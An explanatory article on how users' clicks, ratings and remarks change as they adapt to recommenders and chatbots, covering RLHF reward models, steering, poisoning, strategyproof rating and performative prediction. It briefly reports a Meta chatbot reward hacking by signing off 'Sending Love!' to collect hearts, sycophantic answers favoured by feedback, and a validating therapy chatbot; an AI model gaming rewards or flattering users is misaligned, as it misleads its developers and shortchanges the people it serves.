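# How user feedback signals change when users adapt to a learning system

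## What feedback signals are and why users change them

Many online services are *learning systems*, meaning software that updates its behaviour from data its own users generate. For example, a music service chooses songs based on what its listeners have played and skipped, and the company behind a chatbot adjusts the program partly based on which answers users have praised or complained about. A *feedback signal* is any recorded user action from which the system learns, such as a click, a star rating, an hour of listening, or a typed correction.

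Users also learn, by seeing what the software does after a click or a complaint. They form an idea of how it works, right or wrong, and begin to click and complain differently. *User adaptation* is a change in behaviour caused by what a user has learned or believes about the system. It matters because the software usually keeps treating the signal as it did before. A like that used to mean "I enjoyed this" may now mean "play me more of this later", but the system records both the same way.

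### A music recommender and a chatbot

Spotify says that actions such as searching, listening, skipping and saving shape a listener's "taste profile", its running estimate of what that person likes. These actions are *implicit feedback*, behaviour from which the service infers preferences. A tap on the thumbs-down button is *explicit feedback*, because the user gives it as a judgement. *Engagement* is the broader term for measured use of a product, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits.

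Ratings and viewing records have to be interpreted differently. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone, without ratings. A high rating indicates strong liking, but a high viewing count only gives more confidence that the user likes the show at all, since someone may watch a favourite film once but a merely tolerable series every week. They therefore calculated preference and confidence separately. If *r* is the number of times a user watched a show, the preference *p* is 1 when *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the confidence in that preference is *c* = 1 + α*r*. Each repeat viewing adds α to the confidence, whatever the user's reason for repeating. With α at 40, which worked well in their tests, a show the user never watched counts as a dislike with confidence 1, and a show watched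 twice counts as a like with confidence 81.

A chatbot learns in more steps. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing. Developers then apply reinforcement learning. In the simple description given by OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The update changes the model's *policy*, the rule by which a system (or a person) chooses an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ratings are based on people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, traces it from early systems in which people scored an agent's actions to work in 2017 in which they compared clips of Atari gameplay.

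Nobody can judge every response by hand, so developers build a *reward model*, a model that learns to predict human approval and whose score then serves to train another model. People see two answers, *y* and *y′*, to the same prompt *x* and pick one. In the usual formula the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and

P(people prefer *y* to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))).

Equal scores mean each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Developers can also repeat the process and refine the reward model with new human feedback on the updated chatbot, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

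The people who compare answers are often paid annotators with written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, instead used feedback from Meta's ordinary users to build a reward model that predicts whether an answer will receive a heart, or "Love" reaction. They call the hearts implicit feedback, though a heart is a deliberate judgement and fits the definition of explicit feedback better. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. Because explicit feedback is so scarce, developers turn to implicit signals. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse and eye movements of paid online workers as they read chatbot answers. With these recordings, they could predict which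 of two answers a worker preferred 64% of the time, compared with 55% from the text alone. But the mouse followed the eyes closely only on longer answers, where readers had to scroll.

Conversation holds a richer signal, since people rephrase, correct and ask again. How far developers can trust it depends on its *signal reliability*, meaning how well it predicts the quality it stands for, such as enjoyment or a correct answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the content of such remarks improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, harder ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports more hopeful results. Given the user's remark from a real conversation, a small model repaired its answer in 53% of cases, compared with 26% without the remark, and a large model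 did so in 89%, compared with 70%. However, an automatic judge scored these repairs, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with human checks. The judge was far more dependable on answers that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, and remarks helped there too, but those remarks were written by a model. The researchers' filter also kept just under half of the real remarks as useful to anyone with the same question. The rest were often personal, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

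Both systems form a *feedback loop*, in which the system's output shapes the data it next trains on. A listener who changes her habits may soon find different songs in her own list. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers mostly take effect through the next training round, which changes the chatbot for everyone, so individual users have less reason to plan their ratings unless the product also keeps a memory of them.

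### The assumption that adaptation breaks

Most of this machinery rests on an assumption that economists call *exogeneity*. In recommendation it means that a person's reaction depends on the item and not on the algorithm that picked it. If *Z* is the item, *B* the user's behaviour and *A* the algorithm, then

P(B | Z, A) = P(B | Z).

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) illustrates exogeneity with a skipped YouTube video. If exogeneity holds, the viewer would have skipped the video whichever algorithm recommended it, so YouTube can attribute the skip to the viewer's taste and recommend accordingly. The paper's counterexample is a Facebook user who doesn't click on an interesting post because she expects a flood of similar posts if she does. She would have clicked if she had believed that Facebook ignored clicks.

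When the equation fails, data that a company gathers under one algorithm poorly predicts what the same people would do under another. This is a special case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on. It is hard to handle because the new algorithm can itself cause the shift.

### How users adapt

As users become more skilled, their feedback signals can change even if they aren't trying to influence the system. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classify a repeated or reworded question as negative feedback. When a newcomer rewords a question, the answer probably did miss the point. But an experienced user may reword a question after a good answer to get a second version for comparison, so the rewording is weak evidence about the first answer's quality.

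*Steering* is more deliberate. A user steers by acting to make the system serve their wishes better later, even if the action misreports their present reaction. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spotify user who ignores a "guilty pleasure" song he likes because he fears hearing too many like it. His taste hasn't changed, but he misreports it to get better recommendations, which the service also aims to provide. The paper's laboratory experiment found that listeners do steer.

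A user who is *gaming* a system gets the benefit attached to a signal without the thing the signal is meant to measure. For example, a pupil might click through a tutoring program's hints until the answer appears, then type it in for credit. Some writers call this reward hacking by users, but *reward hacking* more often refers to a trained model scoring well on its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A version of Meta's chatbot, for instance, began closing with "Bye! Sending Love!" and received hearts for it.

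In *poisoning*, users give false feedback to change how the system treats other people. For instance, they might approve abusive answers so that strangers receive more of them. In the best-known case of people setting out to corrupt a learning system, hostile users fed abuse to Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot. Han and colleagues warn that feedback on Meta's chatbot is occasionally adversarial.

Standards and tastes can also change while users give honest feedback. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to the first working code a chatbot wrote for her may not rate better code a month later, because she has come to expect it. Such feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning that it varies with how the learner has been behaving as well as with the action. Similarly, if a listener grows fond of ambient music because the recommender kept playing it, his old skips no longer reflect his taste. If a friend had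 introduced him to the music, the skips would be just as outdated, but the change would not count as adaptation to the system because the system did not cause it.

Users may also put less effort into feedback over time. A user who marks ten bad answers and notices no improvement will probably not mark the eleventh. Her silence is then no longer good evidence that an answer was acceptable, and the remaining ratings increasingly come from people who have not given up. Asking for ratings more often is not a simple fix. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which frequent requests lowered satisfaction.

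According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the law alongside reward hacking by models, but it applies equally to users who know what their clicks affect.

If a platform switches to another signal, users may adapt to that one as well. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry describe a scenario in which Facebook notices that people ration their likes and begins to track how long they pause on each post, which they had no reason to manage. Once users find out, they start to manage their scrolling too.

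### Other reasons why a signal misleads

Much feedback is unreliable even before users adapt to the system. Hu and colleagues mention that a purchase may be a gift and that a television may be on while the viewer sleeps. Spotify long treated everything a listener streamed as representative of that person's taste. In Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), an engineer reports that sleep music made up over 30% of his listening and that his weekly recommendations filled with sleepy piano. He played the music to help him sleep, not to influence his recommendations. Feedback on chatbots also has initial biases. OpenAI concedes that user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer.

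Engagement has a bias of this kind that can grow as a service "improves". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips, or may wish that the host would take the bowl away. In their model, each item has a probability *p* of triggering an impulse to take the next one. The user's more considered self still wants to go on after each item with probability *q*, gains *v* per item on average until it has had enough, and gives up *W* per item in time that it could have spent elsewhere. For a user who visits at all, the expected session length and the expected net value are

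length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

As an invented example, let *v* be 2, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.9. If *p* is 0.5, a session lasts 11 items on average and is worth 9 to the user. If the service moves to more tempting material and *p* rises to 0.9, the session lasts 19 items and is worth 1. Engagement rises by nearly three quarters and the session's value falls by nearly 90%, without the user adopting any new strategy towards the algorithm.

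Changes to the model can also shift the signal. OpenAI made five major updates to one ChatgPT model, GPT-4o, in about a year, and a rise in thumbs-up after any of them might mean that the answers got better (or more flattering). In Meta's trial, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. One version drew 28% more hearts than the baseline, and because assignment was random, they can attribute the difference to the model.

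The mix of users and uses changes too. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. The increase could come from new users or from existing users who had come to trust the program, and only the second would be adaptation. The mix can also change within one account, such as when a parent hands the phone to a child.

### The same number of likes

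Adaptation can escape notice. Suppose a music service plays 1,000 songs and listeners enjoy half of them. At first they press "like" on 30% of the songs they enjoy and 3% of the others. Later, some listeners press it less often on guilty pleasures, and some press it on songs they didn't enjoy to hear more from the same artist. The rates become 20% and 13%, but the total is still 165 likes.

| Out of 1,000 songs | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
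|---|---|---|
| Likes on the 500 enjoyed songs | 150 | 100 |
| Likes on the 500 other songs | 15 | 65 |
| All likes | 165 (16.5%) | 165 (16.5%) |
| Share of likes that mark enjoyment | 91% | 61% |
| Share of songs without a like that listeners enjoyed | 42% | 48% |

A dashboard that counts likes would show no change, but a recommender that treats each like as a sign of enjoyment now learns from 65 false examples instead of 15. A missing like is also less informative than before, because the listener enjoyed nearly half of the songs that now go without one.

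The other explanations would often, but not always, produce different figures. With initial bias, the share would have been 61% from the first day. If the recommender had improved, so that listeners enjoyed 700 songs in 1,000 and kept their original habits, likes would have risen to 219 and 96% of them would have marked enjoyment. A changed mix of users is harder to rule out. Suppose half of the songs now go to newcomers who like 10% of what they enjoy and 23% of the rest, perhaps because they are promoting favourite artists, while the old listeners carry on as before. The pooled rates would then be 20% and 13%, and every figure in the right-hand column would be unchanged. To distinguish a changed mix from adaptation, the service would have to follow the same listeners over time and find out which songs they enjoyed by some means other than the like button.

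## Models of a user who plans for the system's next move

A user who steers a recommender often gives up a little enjoyment now to get better recommendations later. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this trade-off as a game between a user and a platform. They use these models to identify when steering benefits the user and to predict how it affects the platform's data.

### The naive user and the strategic user

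In the version that Cen and colleagues set out in their 2024 paper, the platform makes a recommendation *Z* in each of *T* rounds. The user responds with a behaviour *B*, such as "listen for 50 seconds and press like", and receives a payoff *U*(*Z*,*B*). A naive user always picks the behaviour with the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user has a belief *A* about how the platform turns past behaviour into future recommendations, and picks the policy that maximises her expected total:

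E[U(Z₁,B₁) + U(Z₂,B₂) + … + U(Z_T,B_T)], given A.

If *T* is 1, there are no later rounds to influence, so the two users behave identically. With more rounds, the naive user still behaves as she would in a single round, whatever she believes about the algorithm, while the strategic user's behaviour depends on both *A* and *T*. The strategic user's belief about the algorithm need not be correct. She also gives up less by distorting some actions than others. She loses nothing by pressing "dislike" on a song she likes, because it sounds the same either way, but if she cuts the song short she misses the rest of it.

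In an invented case modelled on an example in the same paper, a woman who enjoys cat videos in small doses comes across one worth 1 to her. She believes that clicking on it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 0.3 each, and that skipping it will bring a mix of videos worth 0.5 each.

| | Now | Next ten recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 4 |
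| Skip | 0 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 5 |

She skips a video she wanted to watch, and the platform logs a dislike. A naive user with the same tastes would have clicked. She would have clicked too if she had expected fewer than five further recommendations, because the skip improves each one by only 0.2. Her choice also depends on what she thinks the platform measures. If she thinks it tracks viewing time, she may watch only part of the video. If she thinks it tracks only likes, she can watch to the end and withhold the like.

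### When steering helps the platform and when it misleads it

The platform can gain when a user misleads it in this way. In their 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues imagine a film service that earns 1 for every click and recognises only three types of viewer: those who click on horror, those who click on comedy and those who click on anything. Suppose a viewer likes 60% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classifies her as someone who clicks on anything and shows her equal numbers of each, so she clicks on 35 films in every 100. If she ignores the comedies, the service classifies her as a horror fan and shows her horror 99% of the time, so she clicks on about 59 films in every 100. Both she and the service are better off, although the service has wrongly inferred that she never likes a comedy.

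This works because the viewer and the service have similar goals and she knows how the service will interpret her clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that if their payoffs are identical, the service never does worse with a strategic user than with a naive one, as long as its algorithm stays fixed.

A user who plans ahead can lose the benefit if her belief about the platform is wrong. If the platform in the cat-video case ignores single clicks, the next ten recommendations are worth 0.5 each whether or not she clicks. Clicking would have given her 6 in total, but by not clicking she gets 5. The platform gains nothing either, and it records a false dislike.

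False records can also lead the platform to mispredict the effects of changing its algorithm. Suppose the film service plans to demote toxic content, and its filter would hide most of the horror films our viewer likes and most of the comedies she dislikes. According to its records, she never clicks on comedy, so the service predicts fewer clicks. But she would start clicking on the remaining comedies, and could well click more than before. Cen and colleagues prove that clicks can rise when the platform predicts a fall. They also prove that a more detailed model of the user doesn't solve the problem, since a platform that can represent almost any pattern of clicks may still badly mispredict the effect of a tiny change in its algorithm. With naive users, the error shrinks as the model becomes more detailed.

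More detail can make things worse. Suppose the service adds a fourth type of viewer, one who clicks only on the few kinds of horror that our viewer has been clicking on. This type fits her record better, but it comes with a narrower feed that she would enjoy less. To get her old feed back, she has to distort her clicks further, which may leave the service worse off.

The interests of the two sides can also conflict. Cen and colleagues mention Uber drivers who learned that the algorithm did not penalise cancellations, and then cancelled low-paying rides they would normally have accepted. The drivers gained, but Uber wants its riders picked up quickly. Its cancellation data would also be a poor guide to what the same drivers would do under a stricter rule.

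Cen and colleagues suggest that platforms remove users' reasons for steering. They call a platform trustworthy if no strategy serves a user better than behaving naively, and if behaving naively gives her at least some minimum payoff. Without the minimum, a service that recommended only videos everyone hates would count as trustworthy, because users would gain nothing by steering.

### Why minority tastes may look exaggerated

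*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows that steering can do harm even when the platform's goals exactly match its users'. In the paper's model, the platform shows a new user random content during a trial period and tracks what she consumes. It then settles on one kind of content for her, assuming that people consume what they like.

The main example has two groups of viewers, a majority and a minority. Each group has its own content, and both enjoy mainstream content. The platform treats a viewer as part of the minority if she watched any minority content or nothing at all. It treats everyone else as part of the majority.

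A simplified version shows why a minority viewer might avoid the mainstream. In it, she likes everything in the mainstream and minority categories, and during the trial she comes across a third of an item from each on average. Watching mainstream content is then worth 0.33 to her. But there is a 28% chance that she meets at least one mainstream item and a 72% chance that she meets no minority item, so there is a 20% chance that both happen and the platform puts her in the wrong group. The future counts twice as much as the present, so she loses 2 if she is misplaced, which makes her expected loss 0.41. She therefore does better to skip every mainstream item, even though she would enjoy them. Majority viewers don't have this worry, so they watch what they like.

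In Haupt and colleagues' example, the minority viewer also watches every minority item, even those she dislikes. The example does not fully support this behavior, because under the platform's rule a viewer who avoids everything else gets minority content anyway. Watching disliked minority content would help a viewer who also watches mainstream content and needs to offset that viewing.

The platform infers from this that minority viewers have no interest in the mainstream, so it treats mainstream viewing as even stronger evidence that someone belongs to the majority. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member of the group that distorts its viewing would do at least as well if the other members stopped. One of their remedies is for the platform to promise to ignore mainstream viewing when it chooses recommendations. Another is for it to assume that the minority is somewhat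 larger than it appears from the data.

But a service can neglect a minority without any steering. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) assumes passive users and a platform that measures their tastes with error. For example, minority tastes might be at 0 on a scale and majority tastes at 1, with normally distributed measurement error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. If 10% of users belong to the minority, a platform that gives each user the content of their likelier group will recommend minority content only about 6% of the time, and more than half of the minority will get majority content. This is initial bias, and it would be there on the first day. The result depends on the errors being symmetric. If the platform measures the minority's tastes more accurately than the majority's, minority content can get more than its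 share, up to twice as much.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes a related bias, in which a platform that explores little and compresses its preference data into a few broad patterns can lose the minority's tastes altogether while serving the majority perfectly. The paper then studies when minority users can improve the recommendations by acting together, even though their signals would no longer be honest.

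### Users at odds with themselves

In the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's considered self decides whether to visit the service at all. In the earlier example, raising *p*, the chance that an item triggers the impulse to go on, from 0.5 to 0.9 produced a 19-item session worth only 1 to the user. If the service now raises *p* to 0.91, the expected value of a visit drops just below zero. The considered self foresees this and stays away, so session length falls from about 20 items to none. A service that measured only session length would have seen steady improvement until then.

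Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the service had instead found content that held the considered self's interest for longer, with *p* still at 0.5, a 19-item session would have been worth 17 to the user rather than 1. Engagement is the same in both cases, so the service cannot tell from session length alone which kind of content it has found.

The considered self in this model plans for her own weakness but never tries to influence what the platform learns, so the misleading signal is another case of initial bias. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), the considered self can also steer the algorithm. She decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long, while the algorithm's objective is to maximise total engagement.

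Suppose that a user watches a tempting video for ten minutes and a useful one for four. If she accepts whatever she is offered, the algorithm will keep offering the tempting one. She can change that by accepting it less than 40% of the time, because it then averages less than four minutes of viewing per offer. This is enough if users like her make up a large enough share of the audience. If other people's taste for the tempting video dominates, the algorithm will start with that video anyway, and she has to refuse it every time.

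Whether refusing is worth it depends on how much she cares about the future. Let the tempting item be worth *a* to her and the useful one *b*, and let γ be the weight she gives to each step relative to the one before. Accepting the tempting item forever is worth *a*/(1 − γ). Refusing it once and getting the useful one from then on is worth γ*b*/(1 − γ). Refusal is better if γ is greater than *a*/*b*, which Shirali restates as a condition on her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ):

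1/(1 − γ) > b/(b − a).

If the useful item is worth 1 and the tempting one 0.5, the user needs a horizon of more than 2 steps to turn down the tempting one. If the tempting one is worth 0.9, she needs more than 10, because each later step brings little improvement. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting item every time.

This is how far ahead she has to care, not how long she must hold out before the system changes. In this model a single refusal can change the recommendations, because Shirali assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. A real system would have to learn that, and the model does not include an estimate of how many days or refusals it would take.

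A slightly annoying button can reduce how far ahead the user must plan. If pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 0.06, the required horizon in the harder case falls from 10 steps to 7. She can press the button to show that she does not want the tempting video and still watch it just under 40% of the time, so she gives up less while she steers the system.

Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that always validates its user's feelings may keep the conversation going longer and delay her progress. She would have to turn down conversations she finds pleasant in order to get ones that help her.

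### Paying to win a decision

Steering resembles *strategic classification*, a problem best known from a 2016 paper by Hardt and co-authors, but the person has a different aim. In strategic classification, someone with features *x* changes them to *x′*, at a cost *c*(*x*,*x′*), to get a favourable decision *h*(*x′*). She picks the *x′* that maximises *h*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*,*x′*).

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point costs her 0.02. Anyone who starts between 550 and 600 will gain by raising her score to 600. The lender can keep these applicants out by raising the cut-off to 650, but then an applicant who starts at 610 has to spend 0.8 to get a loan she should have received without spending anything.

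The applicant wants the loan whether or not she is a good risk, so her behaviour is close to gaming as defined earlier. A Spotify listener who steers her recommendations usually wants the service to learn her taste accurately. She also uses the service repeatedly, and it learns from her behaviour, whereas the lender makes a single decision with a rule that is already fixed. Cen and colleagues note that in a later version of strategic classification, people want the correct decision rather than a favourable one. This version is closer to recommendation but still covers only one decision.

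### Raters who exaggerate

A recommender can give each listener a different playlist, but a chatbot trained on everybody's ratings behaves largely the same way with all its users, so a rater who wants different behaviour has to outweigh the other raters.

Suppose three raters train a chatbot to give either short or long answers. Two of them prefer long answers, and each would lose 1 point if the chatbot switched to short ones. The third would gain 1 point. If the developer adds up the three preferences, the total is −1 and the chatbot gives long answers. But if the third rater claims she would gain 3 points, the total becomes +1 and the chatbot gives short answers.

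| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1/3 (long) | −1 (long) |
| Rater 3 exaggerates | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1/3 (short) | −1 (long) |

Raters normally compare pairs of answers rather than report numbers, but they can still exaggerate. Under the formula in the previous section, a rater with a true preference of 1 picks the shorter of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time. To pass for someone with a preference of 3, she picks it 95% of the time. The other two raters then have a reason to exaggerate in the opposite direction, and the developer gets comparisons that overstate how much everybody cares about length.

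Using the median, or middle value, removes the incentive to exaggerate. It stays at −1 however large a number the third rater claims, and the other two already have what they want. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose the third rater really would gain 3, perhaps because she listens to the answers through a screen reader. Short answers would then be better for the group, but the median still gives long ones. The developer receives the same three numbers whether the third rater is exaggerating or telling the truth, so no rule based on those numbers alone can get both cases right.

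Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how much a developer has to give up for honest feedback in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. They prove that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by pretending to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, herself included.

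They also prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction. The proof relies on the classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options. Either can leave average satisfaction low, because the deciding rater may want what all the others hate, or both options may be useless. These are worst cases, and raters who broadly agree could do much better.

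Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case mainly by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently, for example making them shorter without making them less thorough. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, takes the median weights, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious reading of the remaining uncertainty. The method is only approximately strategyproof, because a rater can still gain by misreporting. The maximum gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it.

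The quality guarantee requires more comparisons from each rater as the group grows. One part of the bound on the loss in average satisfaction falls as the number of raters, *k*, increases, but another part is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons from each rater. A developer who doubles the number of raters therefore needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part from growing. Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical.

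The paper shows mathematically what raters could gain by exaggerating, but it has no data on whether they do. A paid annotator with guidelines may not care how the finished chatbot behaves. An ordinary user may care a great deal, but her rating is one among millions, so she gains little by exaggerating unless many others do the same.

### How much users have to know

These models rely on strong assumptions about what users know. In Shirali's model, the user knows exactly what each item is worth to her. In the 2023 model by Cen and colleagues, the user understands the platform's algorithm perfectly. Cen and colleagues say that an imperfect understanding would only worsen the effects they describe, but they leave that case to future work.

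*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will not act strategically and will have very limited ability to calculate. It predicts that those who do act strategically will mostly promote their favourite creators, which is fairly cooperative. It also suggests that users would have less reason to manipulate recommendations if services explained them and let users state their preferences.

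The cat-video case supports some of this scepticism, because the decision to skip depends on precise estimates that few people could make while scrolling. The user thought the recommendations after a click would be worth 0.3 each. If they are worth more than 0.4, she should have clicked. She should also have clicked if she is impatient enough to value each later recommendation 15% less than the one before it, because skipping then gains her only 0.91 in the future, less than the 1 she gives up now.

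However, people can steer their recommendations without calculating anything. A user who follows the rule "don't click on it or you'll get more of it" will also skip the cat video, and the platform will still wrongly record that she dislikes it. She may follow the rule even where it does her no good, such as on a service that ignores clicks. So users' limited foresight is a good reason to doubt that they steer well, but a weaker reason to believe that their clicks show what they like.

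Cen and colleagues model users who think about how a platform uses their data without much regard for when the consequences arrive. Such users would steer just as much if the platform waited longer before using new data, so Cen and colleagues doubt that a delay would discourage steering. A delay could discourage it if users gave consequences less weight with each step they had to wait.

A naive user acts the same whatever she hears about the algorithm and however long she expects to use it. If people change their behaviour when only their beliefs about these things change, at least some of them are not naive. This test of the basic model works even if users plan poorly. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues varied both beliefs.

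## Models of repeated retraining and user adjustment

Retraining can change what users do even if none of them plans ahead. Suppose a forum predicts the score of each new post (upvotes minus downvotes) and displays the prediction beside it. Some readers like to upvote posts they expect to be popular, so a higher prediction brings in more upvotes. The forum retrains on those votes and predicts higher scores, which bring in even more upvotes.

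*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general mathematical framework for such loops. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's opening example, a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

### When retraining settles down

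Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with *D*(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Their framework, performative prediction, doesn't require knowing why the data change. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction assumes people's data respond smoothly to the model, while models of strategic users start from people's goals. *D*(θ) can represent data from both a listener who plans several songs ahead and a reader who follows the crowd.

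The *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly the data respond. For any two models θ and θ′,

distance between *D*(θ) and *D*(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. If ε is 0.5, changing θ by 1 moves the data by at most 0.5 on average.

Suppose for simplicity that the forum shows the same prediction θ beside every new post, and that the average score is then 10 + εθ. Each retraining minimises the squared error by setting θ to the latest average. The table starts from a prediction of 10. In its last column, readers vote down posts they consider overrated, so each predicted point lowers the average by 1.2 (ε = −1.2).

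| Prediction after | Each point adds 0.5 | Each point adds 1.2 | Each point subtracts 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 retraining | 15 | 22 | −2 |
| 2 retrainings | 17.5 | 36.4 | 12.4 |
| 3 retrainings | 18.75 | 53.7 | −4.9 |
| Long run | approaches 20 | grows without limit | swings ever more widely |

In the first case, the gap between the prediction and 20 halves with each retraining. At 20, the average score is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining does not change the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model fits better on the data this model produces. In the second case, each extra point in the prediction raises the average score by more than one point, so the numbers grow until the forum runs out of voters and the formula stops applying.

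Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature as the model moves away from its best fit, so the data determine the best model more precisely when γ is high. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error in the forum, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1.

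Retraining can fail above that threshold, but it doesn't always. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrains its model while applicants adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones, although only the smallest value tested, 0.01, was below the threshold. The starting data described 18,357 real people, but the researchers specified how applicants respond, so the simulation doesn't measure how sensitive real borrowers are.

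If people's behavior changes abruptly in response to the model's predictions, there may be no stable model. Suppose people do the opposite of what the model predicts, so that the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the model's predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Developers can retrain more cautiously. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method that penalizes large changes between one model and the next. A simple version for the forum would move the prediction only halfway to the latest average. If readers push back, the predictions run 10, 4, 4.6, 4.54 and settle. But if readers pile on at 1.2 points for each predicted point, the predictions run 10, 16, 22.6 and keep growing. Smaller steps can correct overshooting, but they only slow a self-reinforcing loop.

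### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model fits its own data better than any other model would. But another model would have produced different data, and might have fitted those better still. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it produces itself:

θ_optimal = the θ that minimises the average loss on *D*(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. To apply their formula to a video service, suppose that half of the viewers are comedy fans (*X* = 1) and half are not (*X* = −1). The model predicts that a viewer will click on a comedy with probability 0.5 + θ*X*. The actual probability is 0.5 + μ*X* + εθ*X*, where μ is the difference that taste makes and εθ is the difference that the prediction makes, perhaps because fans are shown comedies more prominently. The stable and optimal models are

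θ_stable = μ/(1 − ε) and θ_optimal = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ at 0.2 and ε at 0.25, they differ considerably.

| Model | Predicted clicks by fans | Actual clicks by fans | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable (θ = 0.267) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.4) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model overestimates how often fans will click, yet it has the lowest error because its predictions push the click rates of fans and other viewers further apart, which makes clicks easier to predict. Ordinary retraining would move the model away from this optimum. The new data would show fans clicking 80% of the time, so θ would fall to 0.3 and then keep falling towards the stable value.

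"Optimal" refers only to the developer's loss, and viewers may gain nothing from a service that makes them more predictable. A stable model may also have settled on a signal that was biased from the start. The forum's prediction would still converge to 20 if readers had always voted for jokes over useful answers.

The two models are close together when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. If the response is strong, a developer who wants the optimal model has to learn how people would react to models it has never deployed. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists several ways to search for the optimal model, including trial and error and estimating the response first.

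The basic framework keeps *D*(θ) fixed, so the same model must produce the same data whether users are new to it or have used it for a year. This excludes much of what users do, such as becoming more skilled or no longer using the rating buttons. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions in which people lose trust after inaccurate predictions or several developers retrain at once. It also covers generative models that train on their own output. Retraining these models converges if the share of generated material in the new data is small enough. This feedback loop can occur even if users don't change their habits, because the model itself supplies the altered data.

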